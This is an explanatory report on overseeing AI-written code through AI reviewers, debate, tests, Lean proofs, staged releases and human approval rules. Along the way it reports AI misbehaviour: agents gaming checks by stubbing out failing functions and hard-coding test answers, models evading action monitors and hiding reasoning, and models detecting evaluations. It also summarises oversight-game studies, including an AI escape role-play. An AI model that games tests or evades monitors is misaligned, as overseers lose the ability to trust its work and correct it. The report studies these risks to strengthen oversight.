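An AI reviewer can extend human oversight if checking a change is easier than writing it, the reviewer has no reason to let faults through, and people can check the reviewer. A person who cannot read 30,000 changes could then supervise one reviewer that can. This is the basic argument for scalable oversight by AI, and each of its assumptions is open to question.

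A reviewer needs only one failing case to reject a change, but to be sure the change has no faults, it must rule out every failing case. That can take as much understanding as writing the code did. A reviewer's warnings are therefore more trustworthy than a lack of warnings.

In OpenAI's recall test, its reviewer caught many known faults using little compute. This only partly supports the idea that checking is easier. According to Trębacz, the test contained only faults that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed. It therefore provides no evidence about faults that neither the earlier reviewer nor any person had noticed.

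Codex uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it, so Trębacz expects the author and reviewer to improve together. This is an advantage because the reviewer cannot fall behind the author in general ability. The reviewer also seems about as useful on Codex's code as on people's, but when it had less computing power, its recall fell faster on Codex's code than on people's. Shared weaknesses would explain this, since a model may need more effort to notice a mistake that it tends to make itself. Or Codex may have already removed the obvious faults from its code, leaving subtler ones.

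Training could increase the share of faults that a reviewer misses, even without deliberate deception by any model. Suppose a model's code contains 100 faults, of which the reviewer can see 70. The company trains the model to satisfy the reviewer, and 60 of the 70 visible faults disappear. The code now has 40 faults, but the reviewer can see only 10 of them, so its recall has fallen from 70% to 25%. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when an agent runs the reviewer on its own draft and fixes the faults it reports. A second run will then find little, and people may mistake this for proof that the code is sound.

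OpenAI limits this problem by using different checks for training and for reviewing finished code. Trębacz still lists the risk that Codex will learn to write code that its own reviewer will approve, because the same model writes and reviews the code. OpenAI has no direct way to measure this.

### Critique and debate

Researchers have worked for years on ways for a person to use AI advice without trusting it. One is critique, in which a model points out specific flaws and a person decides whether they are real. Saunders and colleagues proposed it in 2022 to help people evaluate a model's answers. OpenAI applied the idea in 2024 with CriticGPT. Trębacz says this work influenced the company's current reviewer, though CriticGPT handled simpler tasks and was not suitable for everyday use.

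Critique works well when a flaw is easy to confirm. If the reviewer says the discount code fails for an order placed in another time zone, the developer can try such an order. Other comments take much longer to settle. Trębacz describes first rejecting a comment from the reviewer, then finding after an hour's investigation that it was correct. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to grade the comments, and they also struggled because they didn't know the code. Critique also gives a person nothing to check when the model has overlooked the flaw.

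In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. One debater might argue that the discount fix is correct, and the other that it fails for customers abroad. If they argue well, the dispute narrows to a point that the judge can settle without understanding the whole change, such as what happens to an order at 11:30 p.m. in another time zone. The method relies on each debater having an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, because a judge who cannot find a flaw alone may still recognise one when a debater points it out.

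Correlated errors weaken debate too. If both debaters are copies of a model that always overlooks time zones, neither will bring them up. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) adds that capable debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. Of the studies cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one found that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, while another found that debate helped them supervise unreliable experts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs beforehand, so that debate would not get credit for answers they already knew. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. For AI judges, the effect depended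 on the model. In one version of the test, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance.

Debate seems to help people, but they still got more than four questions in ten wrong. If a person needed ten minutes to follow a debate about each change, 30,000 changes a day would take 5,000 hours of reading. Teams would have to save debates for the few changes on which reviewers disagree, so a fault that every reviewer missed would not trigger one.

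### When the author is more capable than the reviewer

A company may not want an author and a reviewer from the same model, and may prefer to have an older model that it understands well check a newer one. Engels and colleagues studied how the chance of success changes as the gap in ability grows. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or judge another model correctly, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is *E*ᴳ and its opponent's is *E*ᴴ, the overseer wins with probability

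1/(1 + 10^((*E*ᴴ − *E*ᴳ)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then measured how each game's ratings rise with a model's general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. This let them estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the overseer in general ability:

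| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI character from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates already account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Each step is easier than a single large one, but every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 90% of the time both work 81% of the time.

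These numbers do not predict how code review will go, because the models were playing assigned roles, the games were simple, and the hidden faults in the programs were often obvious to people. How success changed with ability is more informative. More capable judges did better in debate, while more capable debaters were not much more persuasive. In the programming game, more capable authors won more often, mainly because their hidden faults were more likely to work, not because the faults were harder to spot.

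A company that chooses a reviewer may have to trade ability against independence. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10% of bad changes. If the second is a copy whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first one's, the two together miss 5.5%. A weaker model that misses 30% but is completely independent would bring the total down to 3%. With different miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the share that both miss is

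*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The weaker model is the better choice only if its correlation with the first reviewer is below about 0.18. The correlation in Song's experiment was higher, so a weaker reviewer from another company may well be a worse choice than a second strong one.

### Agents that are harder to monitor

Many companies also supervise agents while they work, by having another model read their actions and the reasoning they write out as they work through a problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well such evidence shows what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

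In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated."

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the institute's figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it did so without writing down any steps. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers asked them to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. When researchers told models to get past a monitor that had access only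 to their actions, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones.

The trend may continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. It found that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and that later stages of training can increase its control over what it writes, though it calls these measures imperfect. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

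Monitoring an agent differs from reviewing its code, because a code reviewer can run the discount fix with an order from another time zone without relying on the author's account of the change. The AISI findings are therefore more worrying for gatekeepers that judge an agent's actions than for reviewers of finished changes.

If an AI reviewer can reach a verdict without writing down its reasons, its notes no longer show whether it considered a particular problem, such as time zones. A team could instead ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the notes, such as a list of the cases the reviewer ran and their results. A person can rerun those cases and, more importantly, notice which ones are missing.

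### Having people check the reviewer

People miss many bugs, but they are still a valuable check because they make different mistakes from AI reviewers. In Yang and colleagues' test of 1,000 confirmed bugs, the best model missed about 20% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 36% of the bugs that people had missed. The correlation between people's misses and the model's was therefore about 0.17, compared with 0.31 between Claude's and GPT-5.4's in Song's experiment. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different kinds of faults, but it suggests that a person may add more than a second model that is equally good at finding bugs.

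People can check the AI reviewer with the least effort by reading a random sample of the changes it approved. They should record which model wrote each change, because a reviewer may do well on people's code and poorly on code from its own model. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error rate separately for each pair of grader and author. A company that replaces the model behind its agents would therefore need to test its reviewer again, even if the reviewer has not changed.

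A company can also measure how strongly two AI reviewers' misses are correlated. It could take 100 faults that people found in agents' changes before any AI review, and give the faulty versions to both reviewers. Suppose each reviewer misses 30. If their misses were independent, about 9 faults would get past both. If 20 get past both, the correlation is (0.20 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.52, and the company should look for a different second reviewer. Its own agents' real mistakes suit this test better than faults that engineers invent, because they include the kinds that the reviewers may share.

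Models may also recognise when they are being tested. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网. If a reviewer works more carefully when it suspects a test, its score will overstate its usual performance. A person can avoid this problem by reading a sample of ordinary changes that the reviewer has already passed, since the reviewer can't predict which ones the person will pick.

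## Can tests, proofs and the ability to undo replace reading?

A team can merge a change without reading it if something other than a reader would expose mistakes, or if mistakes are easy to reverse. Tests run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. A proof establishes that the code, or a piece of mathematics, meets a stated requirement in every case. The ability to undo a change limits the damage a mistake can do.

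### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and Claude Code is built on it. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, wanted to move it from Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take over 1,300 hours, and the change that replaced them added about a million lines.

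*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun from Zig into Rust in 11 days in May for about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Claude first wrote a translation guide and tried it on three files. Then, for each file, one copy translated the code while two others looked for faults, seeing only the diff and assuming that the code was wrong. One reviewer found that the program would free the same memory twice, which the compiler had not caught.

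The agents sometimes took shortcuts. When Sumner told them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced the functions that failed with empty stand-ins. Sumner stopped this by telling the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

Bun's existing tests were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms and a manual check had confirmed that none were being skipped. Sumner also read a lot of the new code next to the old.

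These tests were good evidence because the agents had not written them to suit the port, and the old program showed what the new one should do. The online shop's discount fix had neither advantage, because the agent that wrote the fix also wrote its test, and the old behaviour was the fault it was meant to correct.

### What the tests missed

By 8 July, the Bun team knew of 19 faults introduced by the port and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a safety check contained a step that the program needed. Zig always runs such a step, but Rust removes this kind of check from the released version, so live reloading of web pages failed for some users even though it worked in the debugging version.

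In another case, an agent left a temporary value in the code with a note to replace it later. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The tests evidently did not include a project that large.

A human reader might have noticed the temporary number, which had a comment next to it. The disappearing step would have been much harder to spot because the two versions look nearly identical side by side. Reading everything would have taken thousands of hours, and the readers would probably still have missed some of the 19 faults.

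After the merge, the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests, which people review. Claude Code switched to the port in June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. The cloud company Prisma found that the port behaved better than the old version under Prisma's own conditions, but warned that the translated code still needed review.

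The port took 11 days to pass the tests, but according to Bun (2026), the first stable release came out on 20 August, more than three months after the merge. Meanwhile, Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Lockwood is a sceptic, and the team may never have meant to merge many of these pull requests. Still, even with a strong set of tests, the project had to decide what to do with its agents' proposals.

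Tests also become less reliable when agents have an incentive to cheat. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, reports that agents trained to pass tests cheated in 28.57% of cases. An agent can, for example, write the expected answers into the code or alter the test data. When the researchers also monitored how the agents worked, cheating fell to 0.56%, and the share of tasks solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. A company that merges whatever passes its tests should at least prevent agents from changing those tests without a person reading the changes.

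### A proof that nobody has read

A test covers only the cases someone included, whereas a proof can cover every possible case. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, which checks the proofs, accepts one only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone understands it.

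On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that the release had no conventional paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. The code is 17 million lines long, so one person reading 400 lines an hour would need 42,500 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work, to read it.

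The Lean community certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers answered four questions:

1. Is the statement right? The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof.
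2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
3. Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the proof with Mathlib's version and found that they matched.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted it.

The statement itself takes up only a few lines. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number *s* with *ζ*(*s*) = 0,

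Re(*s*) = 1/2, unless *s* is −2, −4, −6 and so on.

A person who wants to know what Alpöge proved has to understand this statement and the definition of *ζ*, but none of the 17 million lines. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the whole proof in just over three minutes on a large computer, and another took about 28. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Without that check, an author could add an axiom that assumes the result and then "prove" it in one step.

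Using several checkers deals with shared mistakes. Lean's kernel has had a bug that could let through a false proof, so checking a proof with it alone would leave some doubt. The other checkers are separate programs. Two of them come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof, a guarantee that no AI code reviewer offers.

But the certificate does not explain the proof. KIberblick noted on 22 November that nobody had yet understood it. That may not matter to a mathematician who only needs the result, but a software team still needs people who understand its code, because they have to repair and extend it.

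### Checking that the right thing was proved

People still have to check the statement, and that can be difficult. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which set out the four questions, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a version that allows all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

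Someone would soon notice this slip, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement true but much easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will pass every check.

Some theorem statements are also very long. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that an AI from the company Axiom has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Reading them would take 14 hours at 400 lines an hour, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. Reading the definitions is still far less work than reading the proof.

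OpenAI's mathematics release in October got much less checking per result. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company posted 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three within 24 hours. Buzzard reports that a sign error caused the withdrawals and that none of the three manuscripts came with Lean code. A proof checker such as Lean would normally catch a sign error, because the next step in the proof would no longer follow.

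About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covers the main result, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it does.

Buzzard expects the remaining checks to succeed, but he wrote in November that nobody had yet done them for many of the papers. Dozens of volunteers set aside other work to check the Riemann proof, but they are unlikely to do the same for hundreds of lesser results. So even when a computer checks the proofs, people can run out of time to check the statements if there are too many.

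### Proving ordinary software correct

In principle, Lean can treat a program much like a theorem. People write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and an agent supplies the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. People then review the specification instead of the code. *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), an interview with Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, discusses how AI is making this kind of verification more accessible and specifications more important.

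Tools for verifying programs are appearing. Velvet, released in October 2025 according to Lean's timeline, verifies programs written in the step-by-step style that most programmers use. The two proof checkers that cannot accept a false proof are themselves verified programs, but they suit verification unusually well because their most important requirement is easy to state exactly.

Everyday software is further behind. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging website written in Lean. Its developer calls it "somewhat" ready for production and "partly" correct by construction. Most of the work was ordinary engineering supported by tests, and the developer formally proved only a few properties. This is progress, since Lean's standard library gained a web server only in April, but a company with millions of lines of code in other languages cannot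 yet expect its agents to prove most of their changes correct.

Even with better tools, it would still be difficult to say what the software should do. If the online shop's specification requires that "every accepted order has a valid discount code or none," a program that refuses every order meets this requirement. Someone has to notice that the specification should also require the shop to accept good orders.

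For the discount fix, a specification would have to define when 30 June ends, including the time zone. An agent that writes the specification might again choose the wrong time zone, and the proof would then guarantee the wrong behaviour. But the developer could read that choice in seconds, in a line or two of the specification, instead of having to find it in the code. This is the best reason to expect proofs to save reviewers' time, and it applies only while the specification stays much shorter and clearer than the program.

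### Releasing changes in stages

Tests and proofs won't catch every mistake, so many companies also limit how far a mistake can spread. The Claude Code team, for example, uses feature flags and releases new versions in stages, starting with a few people. With automatic rollback, software monitors the new version for problems, such as a rise in errors, and restores the old version if these pass a set limit.

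If a fault would cost the online shop $10,000 an hour across all its customers, releasing it to 1% of them would cost about $100 an hour. But the fault is also likely to take longer to appear in a small release. If that 1% of customers place 100 orders a day and the fault affects one order in 1,000, the chance of seeing it on the first day is only about 10%.

Automatic rollback works only for problems that the software can measure. If an online shop's discount code expires at the wrong hour, the site rejects the code without recording an error, so nothing triggers a rollback. The shop may not learn of the problem until a customer abroad complains.

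Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes how the company, which sells tools for monitoring live software, relies on such limits. On its busiest weekdays, merges rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Its engineers use feature flags, release changes in scheduled batches, and put barriers between components so that one failure doesn't bring down the others. They also give each program only the access it needs. Honeycomb reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, such as a deleted database.

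Incidents still rose, from an average of about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. After the first quarter of 2026, Honeycomb hoped that incidents were growing more slowly than changes, but after the second it concluded that they were growing at about the same rate. It now aims to limit the damage from each incident instead of keeping the number down.

With 2.9 times as many incidents, the average cost of an incident has to fall by about 65% to keep the total the same. Honeycomb does not publish that average, and it acknowledges that the extra incidents have strained its teams. Because people there still approve every change, its experience supports using these limits alongside review but does not show what would happen if the limits replaced it.

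Honeycomb compares itself with Intercom, a maker of customer service software that approved 19.2% of its changes automatically as of April. Intercom's downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% even as it released twice as often. Honeycomb attributes this to the checks that Intercom built before it allowed automatic approval, and warns that a company without them could reach the same rate of automatic approval by rubber-stamping changes.

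### When apply-first is cheaper

A simple rule can help a team decide whether to apply a change first and deal with any problems afterwards. Let *p* be the chance that the change does harm, *D* the average cost of detecting and undoing that harm, including the damage done in the meantime, and *R* the cost of reviewing the change. Apply-first is cheaper when

*p* × *D* < *R*.

Suppose an agent changes how the online shop ranks its search results. A review takes 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, so *R* is $25. One such change in 100 makes the results worse and costs the shop $50 an hour in lost sales until somebody notices. Undoing it takes two hours of work, or $200.

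| Time until somebody notices | Cost of a harmful change (*D*) | Expected cost per change (*p* × *D*) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $400 | $4 | Apply first |
| 46 hours | $2,500 | $25 | No difference |
| 30 days | $36,200 | $362 | Review first |

The shop should apply the change first if it will notice a drop in sales within a day or so. So a company that improves its monitoring can reasonably leave more changes unread, even if its agents make as many mistakes as before.

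The rule is slightly biased against apply-first because it assumes that reviewers catch every harmful change. If they catch only a share *c*, review prevents an expected loss of *c* × *p* × *D*. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people resolved 39% of silent defects. Using that figure for *c* moves the break-even point in this example from 46 hours to about five days. *R* should also include any loss from waiting for review.

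Rare disasters strengthen the case for review. Suppose 99 out of 100 harmful changes cost $400 each and the other costs $1 million. The average harmful change then costs about $10,400, and the expected cost across all changes is $104 per change. That makes review cheaper again, even with reviewers who catch only 39% of harmful changes. The shop's records may not show this. After 50 harmful changes, there is still about a 60% chance that none was the $1 million kind, in which case the average cost in the records would be $400.

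### Harm that a rollback cannot reverse

The rule is least reliable when there is no real way to undo the harm, because *D* is then hard to estimate and may have no clear upper limit. In the earlier example, three small changes sent the online shop's customer email addresses to an outside company. Rolling back any one of them stops further leaks, but the company still has the addresses and may have copied them or passed them on.

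A rollback can't unsend messages. If a faulty change tells 50,000 customers that their orders have been cancelled, the shop can only apologise. A staged release that starts with 1% of customers would limit the mistake to about 500 people. The shop could also hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that its monitoring has time to stop them.

A backup can restore deleted records only as they were when it was made. If the shop backs up its database at midnight and an agent deletes it at 6 p.m., restoring the backup loses 18 hours of orders. If the agent can also delete the backup, there may be nothing to restore. Honeycomb argues that "a dropped database is a systems design issue," because somebody failed to build a barrier that would have prevented it. A shop could, for example, mark records as deleted and keep them for 30 days before removing them. That makes deletion reversible, but it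 doesn't work for a customer's legal request to erase data at once.

Harm that people notice late is hard to undo, even when each step was reversible at first. Honeycomb merged about 42 changes on an average weekday in June. If it found a faulty change after 20 working days, about 840 newer changes would be in the code, and some might depend on the faulty one. Restoring the old version would remove all the newer changes, and removing only the faulty change might break those that depend on it. Any wrong prices or balances that the faulty change had written to the database would remain after the code was fixed.

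Somebody then has to repair the system by hand, which requires the understanding that the team lost when it stopped reading. An article by AAIF, a foundation for open-source agent software, quotes an engineer at the company A Place for Mom who calls this problem "comprehension debt." An engineer there can now ship in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand it well enough to fix it at 2 a.m. Undoing a change can therefore take more work as a team reads less, so a value of *D* measured while people still knew the code may be too low later.

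## What should people still approve themselves?

Tests, proofs and rollbacks all leave some decisions to people, such as which time zone a discount code should follow. The five reviewers in the earlier example have ten hours a day for such decisions, however many changes their agents submit. They could spend those hours on plans, general rules or a few kinds of change, or accept fewer changes in the first place.

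### Approving the plan instead of the diff

A team can make its main approval a review of the agent's plan, before the agent writes any code. If 100 daily changes come from 20 plans, the five reviewers have 30 minutes for each plan instead of six minutes for each change. People engage with plans, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of those they see.

Osmani describes the extreme case of Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now builds software alone. Chen ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading code. Chen writes detailed plans, runs 20 to 30 agents in parallel, and steps in when one gets stuck. An automated gate checks the code before it merges. Chen therefore understands the purpose of every change before the code is written, instead of afterwards. Osmani thinks this is rational for Chen, who has no large team and no ten-year-old system to maintain,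 but expects that a team with many users would have far more failures if it copied the method.

The main objection is that an agent can carry out a sound plan badly. The online shop's plan might say "treat codes as valid until midnight, shop time," and the agent might correct the website but leave the mobile app unchanged. If each change has a 95% chance of following its plan, all five changes under one plan will follow it only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

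A plan that a person has approved makes the finished code easier to check. Some AI reviewers passed faulty code because they believed the author's description of it, and the approved plan gives them something better to compare the code with. But they can't find what the plan left out by comparing the code with it. Osmani notes that a model reviews the code in front of it and rarely points out a requirement that nobody wrote down.

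Detailed plans are also less useful when building something takes little time. In Willison's interview, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team says that product managers used to spend months agreeing on a thorough specification before anyone wrote code, whereas an idea can now become a working feature in perhaps a week. Her team releases only features that enough of Anthropic's employees keep using. That tests whether people want a feature better than any plan does, but a popular feature can still leak customers' data.

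In *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, Bakker (2026) suggests a compromise in which developers ask colleagues only about the decisions that matter. For example, a developer might write in a pull request that a setting's default value has changed and ask whether anyone can think of a way this could fail. A developer with no questions writes one sentence saying what changed, why, and that the change needs no further review. A team with enough trust and good automated checks can then merge it.

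This saves colleagues from searching a long AI-written summary for the one point they could help with. But authors can only ask about decisions they have noticed. In the discount fix, the agent chose the time zone, so a developer who hadn't noticed the choice would have marked the change as needing no review. Bakker recommends tools that automatically detect some important changes, such as changes to a public interface that other programs rely on. A tool could similarly flag any new code that handles dates, but somebody would first have to think of checking for dates.

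### Approving a rule once

If a thousand changes all follow one rule, a person can approve the rule instead of each change. Google has done this for years with automatic edits across its whole code base, such as replacing an outdated function everywhere it appears. *Software Engineering at Google*, a 2020 book by the company's engineers, describes the process. An engineer writes a short document giving the reason for the edit and its likely extent, and a committee of experienced colleagues comments on it. A program then splits the edit into many small changes and tests each one.

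At first, Google sent each small change to the people who owned the affected code, but they often gave it only a cursory look. Google now asks them only when their knowledge of the code matters. The other changes go to a global approver, who has the right to approve changes anywhere. The approver uses software to accept changes that match the expected pattern and reads only the odd ones, such as edits that conflicted with someone else's work.

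If an edit touches 10,000 files and reading each change takes two minutes, reading them all takes 333 hours. A committee could spend ten hours reviewing the rule instead and save 97% of that time. But one mistaken approval also has a much greater effect. If the rule breaks one file in 200, approving it lets in 50 faults.

Google's method relies on making the same edit everywhere, so that software can recognise the exceptions. When an agent rewrites each file differently, there is no such pattern, which is why Meta's RADAR checks a language model's changes one by one. Teams can often avoid this problem by having the agent write a script that makes the same edit in every file, instead of editing the files itself. People then read perhaps 100 lines of script.

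Some approvals of a rule are much broader. Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in a team's chat channels, produced 65% of the Claude Code team's product pull requests at the time of Willison's interview. In Wu's example, a user tells it to watch a channel for bug reports, propose a fix for each one, and notify the engineer who last worked on that code. The instruction applies for as long as the channel exists. A person who gives it has approved a kind of work without knowing what the fixes will be. It would be unwise to treat that as approval of the fixes themselves, and in Wu's example Claude Tag still notifies an engineer about each one.

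### Limiting how much arrives

A team can also keep its review standards and accept fewer changes. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) argues that a system stays usable only if it slows or turns away some of the work when it keeps arriving faster than people can finish it. The open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February. In such a backlog, many changes become too outdated to merge, and contributors may lose interest before anyone replies. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not yet trust, and sometimes pauses contributions.

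A cap on open changes limits the average wait, which in a steady queue equals the number of changes waiting divided by the number the team finishes each day. If the five reviewers finish 40 changes a day and allow no more than 80 to be open at once, the average wait is at most about two days. Agents that could produce 100 changes a day would have to leave 60 of them undone, though the loss may be smaller if the cap makes people choose the most useful 40.

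Academic conferences face the same problem with papers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rules limit each author to five papers. Submissions are public, carry their authors' names, and must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

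Even with the limits, STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences. A limit per author restrains only those who would have submitted more, and 333 people writing alone could submit 1,665 papers without breaking it. The total does not show that the limits failed, because there might have been many more submissions without them. But if the committee has the same number of reviewers as before, each paper will get about half as much of their time. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, has a looser limit of 12 submissions per author for 2027 and a separate rule for authors without an earlier accepted paper.

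The video may prove more useful than the cap, because AI has not made explaining a paper on camera quite as easy as writing one. A well-written paper used to be decent evidence that its author understood the subject. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* argues that a fluent description of a code change likewise no longer shows that the person submitting it understands the change. An author could still read an AI-written explanation to the camera, so questions from a reviewer would be a stronger test than a recording.

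Much of the harm from such limits falls on newcomers. A rule that admits only trusted people gives others no way to earn trust by contributing. One analysis cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the changes. A project that shuts them out loses little code at first, but it may lose people who would later have become maintainers. Another study cited there followed 294 code repositories and estimated that one-time contributors' pull requests were merged at a rate 18% lower than they would have been without AI-generated contributions. Some of that drop may be due to worse submissions rather than stricter maintainers.

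Projects can ask contributors for evidence instead of a reputation. Osmani suggests refusing to review any change that comes without a statement of its purpose, test results and proof that somebody ran it. Newcomers can meet these conditions as well as veterans can. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* recommends that a project which closes a change should say what is missing and let the author reopen it with the evidence, so that refusals also teach people how to contribute. However, agents can also produce much of this evidence, and a project that asks for test reports may soon receive thousands that look good.

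### Changes reserved for people

Another approach is to list the kinds of change that always need a person's approval and let the others through. These could include changes to production infrastructure (the systems that run a live service), security, and financial records. Meta keeps code covered by US financial reporting law out of RADAR, and the Claude Code team always requires a person for changes to billing and to the automatic updater. Osmani would decide what needs review by how much harm a failure could do, how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. By that test, a prototype that one person will discard next week needs little review.

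*Who Pays the Review Cost?* offers some evidence about where reviewers themselves draw the line. It surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written largely by AI. The survey asked how likely they were to accept a change that had passed its automated checks without asking for more explanation. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely":

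| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tidying | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Logins and other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

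The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the true effect of AI authorship may be smaller than these gaps. The gap for security code is small, but authorship may still matter there. Few respondents would accept an unexplained security change from anyone, but 17.2% were less willing when AI had written it, and only 4.6% were more willing. Restructuring is meant to leave behaviour alone, so it is only as safe as the tests that would reveal a difference. The gap is largest there, perhaps because readers trust a colleague's claim that behaviour is unchanged more than an agent's.

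In the survey, 171 respondents gave usable answers about which one team rule they would change. A third of them proposed requiring different evidence for different kinds of change. One wanted every AI-written change to a database's structure to include a note on how to reverse it. Another 15% wanted to send certain changes to a particular person, such as the owner of the login system. Both ideas would make the changes reserved for people quicker to judge, because the right person would have the right evidence from the start.

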